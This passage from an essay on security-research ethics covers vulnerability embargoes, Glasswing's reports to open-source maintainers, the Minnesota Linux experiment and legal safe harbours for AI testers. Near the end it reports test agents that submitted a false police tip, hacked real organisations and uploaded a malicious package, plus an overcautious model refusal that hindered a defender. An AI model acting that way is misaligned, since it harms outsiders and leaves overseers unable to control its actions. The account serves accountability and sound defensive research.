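A similar question arises with embargo lists, although their members receive details of one vulnerability rather than a tool for finding many. Most vendors in the PHP embargo of October 2026 had a good reason to be included, because their customers could not install a fix until the vendor had prepared one.

A large hosting company that runs the software only on its own servers has a weaker claim to early notice. If it can repair those servers before the public announcement, its customers are safe while a small competitor's are still exposed, so it may win business. Its size alone doesn't justify that advantage. Large firms also find it easier to get onto the lists for early notice, since they have staff who can receive a secret report at any hour and often know the people who run the list.

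Adding every small firm would be fairer but would make a leak more likely. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking, expanding the PHP group from 100 to 300 members would raise the chance of at least one leak from about 63% to about 95%. A better rule is to admit any company or volunteer that others depend on for the repair, and to keep everyone else's wait as short as possible. Hosting companies that only need to protect themselves would then receive the repair at the same time, whatever their size.

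### Maintainers and the reports they did not ask for

Volunteers often have to check and repair the vulnerabilities that AI finds in open-source projects. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's model took two weeks to patch on average.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a count that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck made from Anthropic's public ledger. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries:

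| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger had gained 4,613 entries since early September but only 15 fixes. It treats the low number of fixes as a failure of the project and compares that number with all the findings on Anthropic's dashboard.

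The comparison is unfair to both Anthropic and the maintainers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains that the 37,966 are candidates from the model, most of which no outside reviewer had checked. Maintainers can't fix vulnerabilities that nobody has reported to them. The 217 is also too low. VulnCheck itself found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and Anthropic's dashboard for the same date showed 629 patches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger leaves out anything that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

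Even if the true number is 629, more than four thousand reports still need a fix. If each of the 4,866 took only two hours to check, one person would need 9,732 hours to check them all, or more than five years of full-time work, before anybody wrote a patch.

Some of that work produces little. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still needed a decision. According to VulnCheck, one report in an earlier batch of five was a real vulnerability. Stenberg's experience may not be typical, because experts have already examined curl closely and it probably has fewer serious flaws remaining. But a false alarm can take a maintainer as long to investigate as a real problem.

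Companies are better placed to fix vulnerabilities than open-source projects. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic product for businesses patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with a less capable model. Over a somewhat longer period, open-source maintainers patched 75 of the 530 serious vulnerabilities reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and the slower process of coordinated disclosure. The businesses also pay people to do the work.

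Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations when it announced Glasswing. The credits can pay for more searching and for draft patches. The donations can pay people, but they come to only about $820 for each of the 4,866 open reports, even if all the money went to the maintainers who received those reports. The Linux Foundation, which received $2.5 million for two security initiatives, argues that Glasswing gives maintainers help against a coming wave of AI-found vulnerabilities. The foundation is a partner in the project, but its argument has some merit, because attackers will search the same code whether or not Anthropic does, and maintainers would rather learn of a serious weakness before anyone is harmed.

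A finder is justified in sending a confirmed report of a dangerous vulnerability, even to a maintainer who is tired of reports, but not in leaving a volunteer to sort through unconfirmed findings that will mostly prove minor or false. The finder chooses how much to search and gains publicity from a large number of findings, so the finder should also pay for most of the checking. Anthropic's free scanning service partly answers this objection because projects have to ask for it. But maintainers who accept still have to sort the findings, and those who refuse know that attackers may run a similar scan.

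### People who read the worst answers

Testing a model's safeguards also means reading what it produces when they fail. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, a critique of how companies test models for harmful behaviour, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) note that harmful material and thinking like an attacker can damage testers' mental health. They cite other researchers for this and give no rate, so it is unclear how many testers are affected or for how long. Wage workers who do this all day are probably most at risk, since researchers can more easily stop or switch projects.

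Lee and colleagues show some of the ways an employer can protect workers. They needed native Korean speakers to translate requests about weapons, terrorism and crime and adapt them to Korean circumstances. The workers could choose whether to handle sensitive content and had access to support for their well-being. A panel of AI models scored the answers, so people did not have to read every one. Being allowed to refuse sensitive content means little if workers lose income by refusing, so an employer should also offer other work at the same pay.

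Protecting testers can conflict with improving language coverage. To measure how reliable a label is, a project normally asks several people to judge the same material independently. Onuoha and colleagues found that projects often skipped this check for the language with the fewest resources, sometimes to spare people prolonged exposure to abuse. The decision was considerate, but it left the Hausa data less certain than the French. If a project has only three suitable Hausa speakers, each must read far more abuse than each of thirty French speakers would.

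More money would let a project train more people and give each of them less to read. The project could also double-check a sample of the material instead of all of it, and report how uncertain the result is. Automatic scoring is a poor substitute for human readers, because a model trained on little Hausa may give wrong scores to the answers that most need checking.

### When researchers break artists' tools

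Many artists believe that AI companies have taken their pictures without permission and now compete with them. In response, Ben Zhao's laboratory at the University of Chicago built two free programs, Glaze and Nightshade. Glaze changes a picture in ways that people hardly notice but that mislead a model about its style, so a model trained on the picture should imitate the artist badly. Nightshade is a poisoning attack, though its users see it as self-defence. It makes a model learn false associations. For example, a person sees a cow in a field, but the model learns from the picture as though it showed a handbag.

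Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr attacked Glaze and two similar tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). They processed protected pictures with readily available methods and trained models on the results. People then compared the models' imitations with imitations based on unprotected pictures. The researchers concluded that someone with little skill could get past all three tools. In 2025 another team published LightShed, which recognises pictures treated with Nightshade and removes most of the protection.

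Hönig and colleagues argue that a false sense of security is worse for artists than knowing the truth. An artist who trusts Glaze may post a whole portfolio that they would otherwise have kept private. Anyone can save the pictures and wait for a better attack, and a later version of Glaze can't protect copies already saved. Albert and colleagues had given a similar warning about clothing meant to hide people from cameras, since someone who relies on an untested design may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

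Glaze's developers reply that they never promised permanent protection. They say on their website that a future method might defeat the tool, and they call it a first step. They describe the purpose of Nightshade as making it more expensive to train on unlicensed pictures, so that companies have a reason to pay artists. A tool that a determined attacker can defeat may still be worth using if most attackers would move on to unprotected pictures. Many artists also have to show their work online to find customers, so they can't simply heed the researchers' warning and keep their work private.

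Which argument is better depends on what the artist would do without the tool. Partial protection has little downside for an artist who would post the pictures anyway, and it may deter a careless imitator, but an accurate account of the tool's limits matters a great deal to someone still deciding whether to post. Nobody has measured how many artists belong to each group. Artists in both groups need to know that the protection can fail, and a demonstration that it already had was more informative than the makers' warning.

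Not everyone necessarily needed the code. Hönig and colleagues told the makers of the tools about their results before publication so that the makers could decide what to advise their users. They then published their methods and released the code. The Chicago team responded with a new version of Glaze intended to resist the attack. The advance notice gave the makers time to change the tool, but even longer notice could not have protected pictures that artists had already posted.

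The researchers had a reasonable case for releasing the code. Their methods relied on publicly available tools, so keeping the code private would barely have delayed a skilled imitator. Other researchers also needed a way to check a claim that the toolmakers had reason to dispute. But the code made imitation easier for people with less skill, and a clear warning would have helped the artists whose work was at risk just as much. For a while, the researchers could have shared the code only with the toolmakers and other scientists, as IBBIS does with sensitive protein data.

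The researchers also notified the people who made the tools, but not the artists who used them. Artists' associations could have helped to write plain advice, in time for the paper's publication, about which pictures were at risk and what Glaze could still do. Few illustrators have anyone to explain what such a paper means for their work, while large AI companies have engineers who can use it to remove the protection from pictures and train on them.

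## Who answers for harm done in the course of research

In August 2020 two researchers at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, sent deliberately flawed code to the developers of the Linux kernel. They wanted to test whether someone could get a vulnerability into an open-source project by hiding it in a small fix. The developers who read the code did not know they were part of an experiment.

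People often confuse causing harm, being responsible for it and being accountable for it. Someone causes harm if it happens because of what they did. They are responsible, and deserve blame, if they chose the act and could have foreseen the result. They are accountable if somebody can demand an explanation and impose consequences. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash and has to answer to the police, but may not be to blame. The Minnesota researchers, by contrast, had foreseen some of the harm they caused but answered to nobody while the experiment was running.

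### The Linux experiment

Wu and Lu (2020) report in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they used an automated tool to find three places in the kernel where only one condition was missing for a vulnerability to exist, along with three real minor bugs. They wrote a patch of fewer than five lines for each bug, and each patch also supplied a missing condition. They emailed the patches from accounts that hid their identities. If a developer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers would immediately point out the flaw, ask the developer not to use the patch, and send a correct one.

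No Linux user came to harm. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, had accepted the resulting paper and later investigated it. According to its programme committee's statement (IEEE S&P, 2021), the researchers sent five patches from two anonymous addresses. Three were flawed, and the developers accepted none of them. Of the other two, one was a valid repair and the researchers had sent the other by accident.

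The developers did lose time. Wu and Lu apologised for wasting it and said they had considered the problem beforehand but could not find a better design. The experiment also carried a risk they did not fully control. Linderud and Torres-Arias, who complained to the conference, pointed out that automated systems copy changes from the main Linux code into other versions, and might copy a flawed patch without its correction.

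### Why the review board's ruling did not settle the matter

Wu and Lu did not consult their university's ethics review board before the experiment, because they did not think they were studying people. In November 2020, after the conference had accepted the paper, Lu posted a summary on Twitter and several readers objected. The conference's chairs then asked the researchers to consult the board, which ruled that the study was not human-subjects research. Wu and Lu explained the ruling by saying that they had examined how a community checks code, not how individuals behave, and had collected no personal information. The conference kept the paper in its programme.

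The board ruled only on whether the developers were human subjects, and it did so after the experiment had taken place, too late to protect them. The committee later found that the researchers had given the board too little detail about what they had done. Even with full details, a decision that the developers were not human subjects would not have settled whether it was right to deceive them, or to submit flawed code to people who maintain software that hospitals and companies depend on.

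In April 2021, the same research group sent the developers five more patches. The university maintains that these came from a separate project and that the group sent them in good faith, though the patches were poor. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman took them for another experiment and banned the whole university from contributing.

The conference's committee now reviewed the paper properly, in more than 170 recorded exchanges among its members. They still disagreed about whether the developers had been human subjects, but they concluded that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected, and that the researchers could have learned as much, with far less risk, from an experiment on a simulated project. They also found that the paper's evidence did not support its main claims. The developers had rejected the flawed patches for various reasons, some unrelated to the planted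 bugs, so the study hardly measured whether reviewers notice such bugs. The benefit that might have justified the deception was therefore much smaller than the first reviewers had believed.

The researchers withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it. Wu and Lu (2021) wrote that they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or leave it as a model for others.

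The University of Minnesota researchers had one serious argument for secrecy, which they gave in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021). Developers who knew about the experiment would have been on the lookout for bad patches. The same problem arises when a company sends its staff fake phishing emails, and the usual answer is that a senior manager approves the test. Wu and Lu came to accept that they should likewise have gone to the project's leaders first. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now go further by requiring the explicit agreement of each developer involved, and state that developers who accept contributions in good faith have not consented to flawed ones. A study could meet this standard by asking volunteers to agree to receive test patches at some unspecified time in the coming year, without telling them which patches were part of the experiment.

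### What conferences changed

One reviewer had briefly raised an ethical concern in 2020, but nobody followed it up. The paper scored in the top 5% of submissions, and because all four reviewers wanted to accept it, the committee never discussed it at its online meeting. For 2022 the conference therefore added a box for reviewers to tick if they had ethical concerns about a paper, and another for authors whose research involved human subjects. A standing ethics committee would examine every marked paper, including those a review board had approved, and could reject any of them regardless of technical merit.

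USENIX has gone further by making every author submit an analysis of stakeholders. Its rules for 2026 also cover most of what went wrong in Minnesota. Researchers who deceive participants should explain why they had to, and should normally tell the participants afterwards. Before experimenting on a live service, they should consider how it could harm the provider and its users, look for other methods even if those are harder, and scale the experiment down. If they discover afterwards that they caused unexpected harm, they should admit it, document it and describe what they did to put it right. USENIX calls it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway, and then write up how others might avoid it.

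### The bodies that can hold researchers to account

Several bodies can call a researcher to account, but each sees only part of the work:

| Body | What it usually sees | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review board | The plan that researchers submit | Changes to the plan, or refusal |
| Conference ethics committee | The finished paper and the authors' answers to questions | Rejection, or publication with a critical statement |
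| Employer | Files, emails and equipment, if it looks | Suspension of the work, discipline or dismissal |
| Funder | Grant applications and progress reports | Conditions on the money, or its loss |
| Court | The evidence that the parties bring | Punishment, compensation or an order to stop |

Of these, only review boards routinely examine a study before it begins, but many security projects never reach one. To find out how well the system works, Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security researchers, including people who had reviewed papers and served on ethics committees. The interviews lasted 48 minutes on average. The participants had all agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably take the subject more seriously than most researchers.

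Some interviewees outside the United States had no review board to consult, and people in industry had the same difficulty. One company researcher got a review only because the project had university partners. Boards also depend on what applicants tell them, and one interviewee had seen researchers disclose as little as possible to get an easy approval. Approval can take three months, which tempts people to describe a study as simple.

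Conference committees understand security better, but they review the work after the experiment and have to rely on the researchers' account of it. One interviewee said that reviewers can judge whether a paper addresses ethical issues but not whether the researchers behaved ethically. After NAACL, a conference on language processing, ran its own ethics review, its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) called the process valuable but very hard to carry out well, and recommended doing as much of it as possible before submission.

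Committees disagree about what to do with a good paper based on an ethically questionable experiment. USENIX once accepted a paper and published a statement that some of its experiments raised significant ethical concerns. Some of the interviewed researchers would have rejected such a paper to avoid setting a precedent. Others thought that rejection came too late to help anyone, and that the field could learn from a published mistake. Publishing the paper with a statement also makes the concerns public. Reviews are confidential, so after a rejection the authors can send the same paper to another conference, whose reviewers may never hear of the problem.

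Employers can see the most of a researcher's work and have the strongest powers to act on it, but they may not check it. According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), the department's leaders learned the details of the Linux study on 21 April, months after the university's own board had ruled on it, and suspended the research that day. Michael Oakes, the university's incoming research head, told Times Higher Education (*Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*, 2021) that Lu had received counselling about the mistakes. Oakes, who had led review boards for 20 years, thought university departments should oversee computer science instead. That would put people with the right knowledge in charge, but they would be judging colleagues whose papers and grants benefit the department.

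Funders could require an ethics assessment before they pay and check on it during the project. Lent and colleagues support this proposal but say such assessments are not the norm in language research. A threat to grants can also make a university defensive. A commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) wrote that the US National Science Foundation had funded the Linux study, and that the university might have had to repay the money if it admitted to experimenting on people. If the commenter was right, the university had a financial interest in the question its board had decided.

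Courts can compel evidence and award compensation, which no conference can do. But somebody has to bring a case, and few people would sue over an hour spent reading bad code. Criminal law is a poor guide to ethics here, because much well-meant research may break it. Lent and colleagues note that in the United States, the protection for good-faith security research comes from Justice Department guidelines for prosecutors, updated in 2022. A researcher may therefore have committed an offence but not face charges.

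The people affected can sometimes impose consequences themselves. Complaints to the conference in late 2020 did not get the Linux paper removed from the programme, but within a week of the ban the university had stopped the research and the researchers had withdrawn the paper. The Linux Foundation also demanded, among other things, that the university's future reviews of experiments on people normally ensure their consent, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. However, the ban also punished students and staff who had nothing to do with the study, and it followed a misjudgement if the university is right that the April patches were honest. The developers then re-examined the researchers' earlier contributions, and one LWN reader counted 85 people who were thanked for helping. Another reader blamed Kroah-Hartman for creating that work.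 But the suspicion was reasonable because the same group had already deceived the developers once, so the researchers share responsibility for the extra work even though they did not order it.

Most people at risk from research have no such power, and there are some researchers whom almost nobody can hold to account. The anonymous person who released a collection of exploits in the summer of 2026 did not submit it to a conference, and GitHub could suspend the collection but not question its author. A company that tests its own AI models may not need a board's approval, pays for the work itself and can publish on its own website. Of the bodies in the table, only the company sees such a test beforehand.

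Many of the researchers whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed wanted a field-wide body to advise on studies before they start. One suggestion was that it approve designs in advance, as in psychology. Nobody knew who would staff it or pay for it. An hour of advice might have been enough in the Linux case, since strangers saw the main objection as soon as they read a summary on Twitter.

### What papers say about ethics

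Published papers are the main record from which outsiders can judge researchers' conduct. Besides their interviews, Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers from the 2024 editions of the four leading security conferences. Researchers compared their judgements on the first 460 and then worked through the rest individually, and the lead author checked a random tenth of all the papers. They looked for any discussion of ethics and for specific topics, most of them from the Menlo Report:

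| Topic | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion of ethics | 839 | 73% |
| Disclosure of vulnerabilities | 257 | 22% |
| Weighing harms against benefits | 159 | 14% |
| Informed consent | 89 | 8% |
| Compliance with the law | 56 | 5% |
| Fairness or equity | 18 | 2% |
| Protection of vulnerable people | 11 | 1% |

Of 116 papers on human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with about one in five of the other papers. Researchers apparently write about ethics where a board or a reviewer has long expected them to. Vulnerability disclosure is also an established custom, which probably explains why it appears more often than any other topic in the table. Fairness has no comparable routine, and few authors mention it.

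Lent and colleagues' survey of language security, which found that the field concentrates heavily on English, was smaller. They searched a large archive of language research for terms associated with common attacks, and estimate that their sample covers at least 35% of such work at the main venues. For each paper, they first read the sections where ethics is usually discussed, then searched the full text for relevant words.

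Of the 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics, and none reported coordinated disclosure. Misuse came up in 37%. Some teams that designed defences said their work carried no risk, or that nobody could misuse it, while another warned that attackers could study its defence to get around it. This disagreement suggests that researchers in the field had no shared idea of what to check for.

These figures do not show that most researchers neglected their duties. Many of the 839 security papers contained proofs or proposed better designs, and their authors may have found little to discuss. In 2024 none of the four conferences required every paper to cover ethics, and authors had limited space. In the interviews, researchers described much more careful thinking than appears in papers. Several had abandoned studies because they could find no acceptable way to do them, and a count of papers leaves those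 studies out. The keyword searches may also have missed discussions that used unusual wording.

None of the papers in Lent and colleagues' sample mentions disclosure, which also has some innocent explanations. Many teams attacked models they had trained themselves, so there was no vendor to warn. Others used older models such as BERT and RoBERTa, though Google and Meta still distributed official versions and could have received a report. A team may also have told a company and not mentioned it. These explanations are less reassuring for papers on newer commercial models, because those teams had a vendor to contact and a good reason to say they had done so.

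An ethics section doesn't prove that a team took care, and a team that wrote none may have behaved better than one that wrote a full page. One interviewee keeps such a section in a standard template, and another feared that requiring one from everybody would produce empty phrases.

Silence is still a failure of accountability, even if it is poor evidence of neglect, because nobody can judge an explanation that the authors did not give. A few facts would often be enough. For example, USENIX asks authors to state whom they told about a vulnerability and what came of it. This takes two sentences, and the vendor can confirm or deny them. A general assurance that the benefits outweighed the harms is much harder to check.

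### When an AI agent does the harm

In the Linux study, people wrote the flawed patches and decided to send them. An AI agent, a model that can take actions such as browsing the web or running programs, may do something during a test that nobody asked for or expected.

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model submitted a form there indicating that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

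The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 9 October, Anthropic published a report on this and other incidents, including one in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

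Some earlier incidents were more serious. In the summer, OpenAI disclosed that during testing its models had accessed systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had compromised the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to be solving capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden item. Irregular, an outside company, ran the tests with Anthropic, and a misunderstanding between the two left the test environment connected to the internet.

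According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against hacking because the tests were meant to measure what they could do. One uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install Python software. Another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

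OpenAI faced a similar complaint about delay. In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

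### Who is answerable when nobody chose the act

The people who designed and approved the test are responsible for the risk of running a model on randomly chosen live websites and letting it submit forms. Some websites are bound to have forms that other people act on, so a harmful submission was foreseeable, even if the false tip to the police was not. No Anthropic employee decided to send that tip, and it would be wrong to blame the company as though one had.

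The hacking tests are harder to judge, because the people who ordered the attacks believed the models couldn't reach any real system. If Anthropic had good reason to rely on Irregular's arrangements, most of the blame may lie with whoever misunderstood them. The organisations whose systems the models attacked can't be expected to work this out, because they had no part in the contract and can't see the records. Anthropic should answer to them first, because it supplied the models and could search the transcripts, and it can then agree with Irregular on who pays. Blaming the model wouldn't help the victims, since a model can't compensate anyone.

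A company can be required to explain an accident without being blamed for it. If it had taken every reasonable precaution, it could say so, show its records and repair the damage. Companies might still object that they would be answering for accidents they could not have prevented, and that they would then test less, leaving users to discover dangerous behaviour. Heavy penalties for whatever a company reports are harder to defend. The public knows about many of these incidents because the companies looked for them and published what they found, and Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI had spoken. Regulators who punish every disclosed accident severely would reward companies that do not look. They would do better to save the heaviest penalties for carelessness, concealment and late notice.

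### Containment, monitoring and prompt notice

Companies that test agents therefore need to prevent foreseeable accidents, notice the ones that happen anyway, and tell the people affected.

Containment means that the agent cannot reach anything real, whatever it tries to do. The hacking tests showed that telling a model it has no internet access does not contain it. Somebody has to check the connection from inside the test environment before the first run, rather than rely on an outside partner's assurance. For tests on websites, a company can use copies of pages, or software that blocks every submission. The second government site shows why telling the agent to stop before submitting is not enough. For tests that need the live web, the company can ask the owners of a limited set of sites for permission. This sample would be less varied than a random one, but the owners would know about the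 tests in advance.

Monitoring has to happen while there is still time to act. Anthropic had kept transcripts and could later search 481 million of them, but unread transcripts do not help the person who receives a submitted form. Reading every transcript is impossible at that scale, but an automatic alert for any message that leaves the test environment would cover the most dangerous cases. In a test with no intended internet access, a single such message is reason enough to stop.

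The company should notify the affected organisation before finishing its own investigation. The police needed to know only which tip was false and when it was sent. Anthropic gives software maintainers seven days to repair a vulnerability that attackers are already using, and it is hard to see why an organisation attacked by Anthropic's own model should wait longer than that to be told. A deadline that starts when the company discovers the incident would not be enough, because a company that never looks would never have to report. Any rule on prompt notice must also set how soon a company has to check what its agents did.

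## What AI companies owe to outside researchers

A company that tests its own models decides how hard to look for problems and how much to tell the public. Outside researchers also test released models uninvited. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) credits them with finding the translation attacks on neglected languages, and with showing that customers could remove a model's safeguards through the retraining services that companies sell. The Federation of American Scientists overlooks these researchers in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* when it complains that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or give to assessors they have chosen.

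A company that sells a model to the public has little excuse for punishing people who test it carefully and report what they find, but it doesn't owe every stranger access to its private files.

### How companies can block outside testing

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven AI companies in early 2024. The terms of service generally prohibited the requests that researchers need to make. To find out whether a chatbot will write hate speech, for example, a researcher has to ask it for hate speech. The company could respond by closing their account or suing.

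The researchers knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, had helped to show that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's accounts without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so Southen soon lost hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts.

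It is unclear how common this was, because the paper relies on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues and withholds most details to protect anonymity. It also leaves out anyone who was too worried to start research. The paper notes that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The written policies are firmer evidence. Only three of the seven companies appeared to have any process for appealing a suspension.

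Fear of losing an account can affect research even if the company never closes one. Some researchers studied milder problems than the ones they thought most important, or shared their results only with friends. Others tested downloadable models, which they could run on their own computers without an account. The products that most people use may therefore get less scrutiny than models that are easier to test.

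### Computer-crime and copyright law

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner has authorised. Prosecutors can bring charges under the Act, and companies can sue. It is unclear how it applies to someone who enters a jailbreak prompt through a valid account. When OpenAI tried to have a lawsuit by the New York Times dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

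In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The department defines this as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. The department can change this policy without Congress, and the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. A study of bias or hate speech may not count as security research. Because the offence depends on a lack of authorisation, a company can remove much of the legal risk by authorising the research in advance.

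Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. A 2023 petition requested one for research into bias in generative AI, which supporters wanted to extend to other kinds of trustworthiness testing. The Librarian refused in October 2024 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who thought that researchers' difficulties came more from companies' control over their platforms than from section 1201. An older exemption for good-faith security research continued, but it was not written for studies of bias. If the Register was right, the requested exemption would not have helped AI testers much, because companies would not have had to restore suspended accounts.

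The European Union has no general legal defence for security researchers. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise intentional, unauthorised access to computer systems, though they may exempt minor cases. The NIS2 directive of 2022 requires each country to appoint a team to coordinate vulnerability disclosure, but only encourages governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers. Protection therefore varies by country. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who act without intent to harm, do no more than necessary and report promptly, but they may not publish without the national cybersecurity centre's agreement. Portugal added its own conditional protection in 2025. A researcher in Ghent who tests a chatbot on a server in Frankfurt can't rely on Belgian law alone.

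Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their most capable models, provided that the evaluators protect private data, avoid disruption and follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 working days. This is close to a safe harbour, but companies don't have to sign the Code, and their promises don't bind prosecutors. The protection also depends on who counts as an independent evaluator. The European Commission sought experts' advice on that question in June (*Call for participants*, 2026) and has since published a report on the resulting workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

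The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for good-faith research, so a researcher who enters a system without permission can commit an offence even if the owner benefits. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. Researchers will not have this defence until Parliament changes the law.

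### Ten state bills and the researcher's tools

Researchers also use AI models to test other people's systems, and companies' filters may block their requests. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examines ten bills on frontier AI (the most capable models) from seven US states. Four have become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The ten bills create no offences or liability for researchers, but none contains a safe harbour for authorised, good-faith security research that uses a frontier model.

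The bills instead require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, which in most cases include cyberattacks. Apart from New Jersey's bill, which doesn't mention cyberattacks, they generally apply to incidents with more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Ordinary security tests cause far less harm than that. Disclose.io worries that developers will still become more cautious, because they can't wait until a disaster to find out which request contributed to it. A legal duty to reduce the risk gives a company another reason to refuse requests that look like hacking.

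Disclose.io presents this as an inference and points out that AI companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. Madhavapeddy had the same difficulty when Claude Fable refused to help look for related problems in a library that needed repair. Nothing connects that refusal to a state law, but it shows how an overcautious filter can hinder a defender.

Connecticut's law is the most helpful of the ten because it defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, which excludes authorised tests. But a company may still refuse to help with an authorised test, and its model has no easy way to check whether the user has the system owner's permission. A better law would require large developers to provide a way to verify that permission, explain any refusal and offer an appeal. Anthropic already checks security professionals before giving them wider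 access, but it alone decides whom to admit.

### Two designs for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, would treat their research as authorised and would waive any terms of service that forbid it. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, test only the systems the rules cover, and keep details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they found somebody's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

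The most important condition of a safe harbour is who judges whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for conventional security research, but each reserved the sole right to make that judgement. A company could therefore withdraw protection from someone whose findings embarrassed it. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, which suggests that at least one company considered the idea workable.

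Protection from a lawsuit is of limited use if nobody reads the researcher's report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, covers what happens after someone finds a flaw. It proposed standard reports and rules for researchers, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and include legal protection, and shared systems to pass reports to every affected company. FLARE-AI was a later attempt at such a shared system.

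Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would extend protection to auditors, who examine a company's private records as well as its products. An auditor is usually much smaller than the company it examines, and might turn down the riskiest systems for fear that the company will sue over a critical report that lowers its share price. The two proposals compare as follows:

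| | Longpre and colleagues (2024) | Brundage and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives protection | Anyone who does good-faith research on a released system | Good-faith researchers and auditors |
| Protection from what | Lawsuits by the company, and account penalties | Legal liability for legitimate testing, and account penalties |
| Conditions | Follow the disclosure rules, respect privacy and avoid disruption | Follow published testing rules and best practices, disclose responsibly, don't take or misuse sensitive information, and don't break other laws |
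| Who decides | A court afterwards, with independent bodies to approve access or review appeals | Whoever settles the dispute afterwards, possibly using standards from a new oversight body |

Brundage and colleagues add the condition that a safe harbour must not leave nobody liable. Suppose an auditor carelessly misses an obvious weakness in a hospital chatbot and approves its protection of patient records, and thieves then steal the records. If the auditor has immunity and the company can say it relied on the audit, the patients may have nobody to sue. This is a good reason to keep paid auditors liable for careless work, but not to withhold protection from a student who reports a flaw for free, because nobody relied on the student to approve anything.

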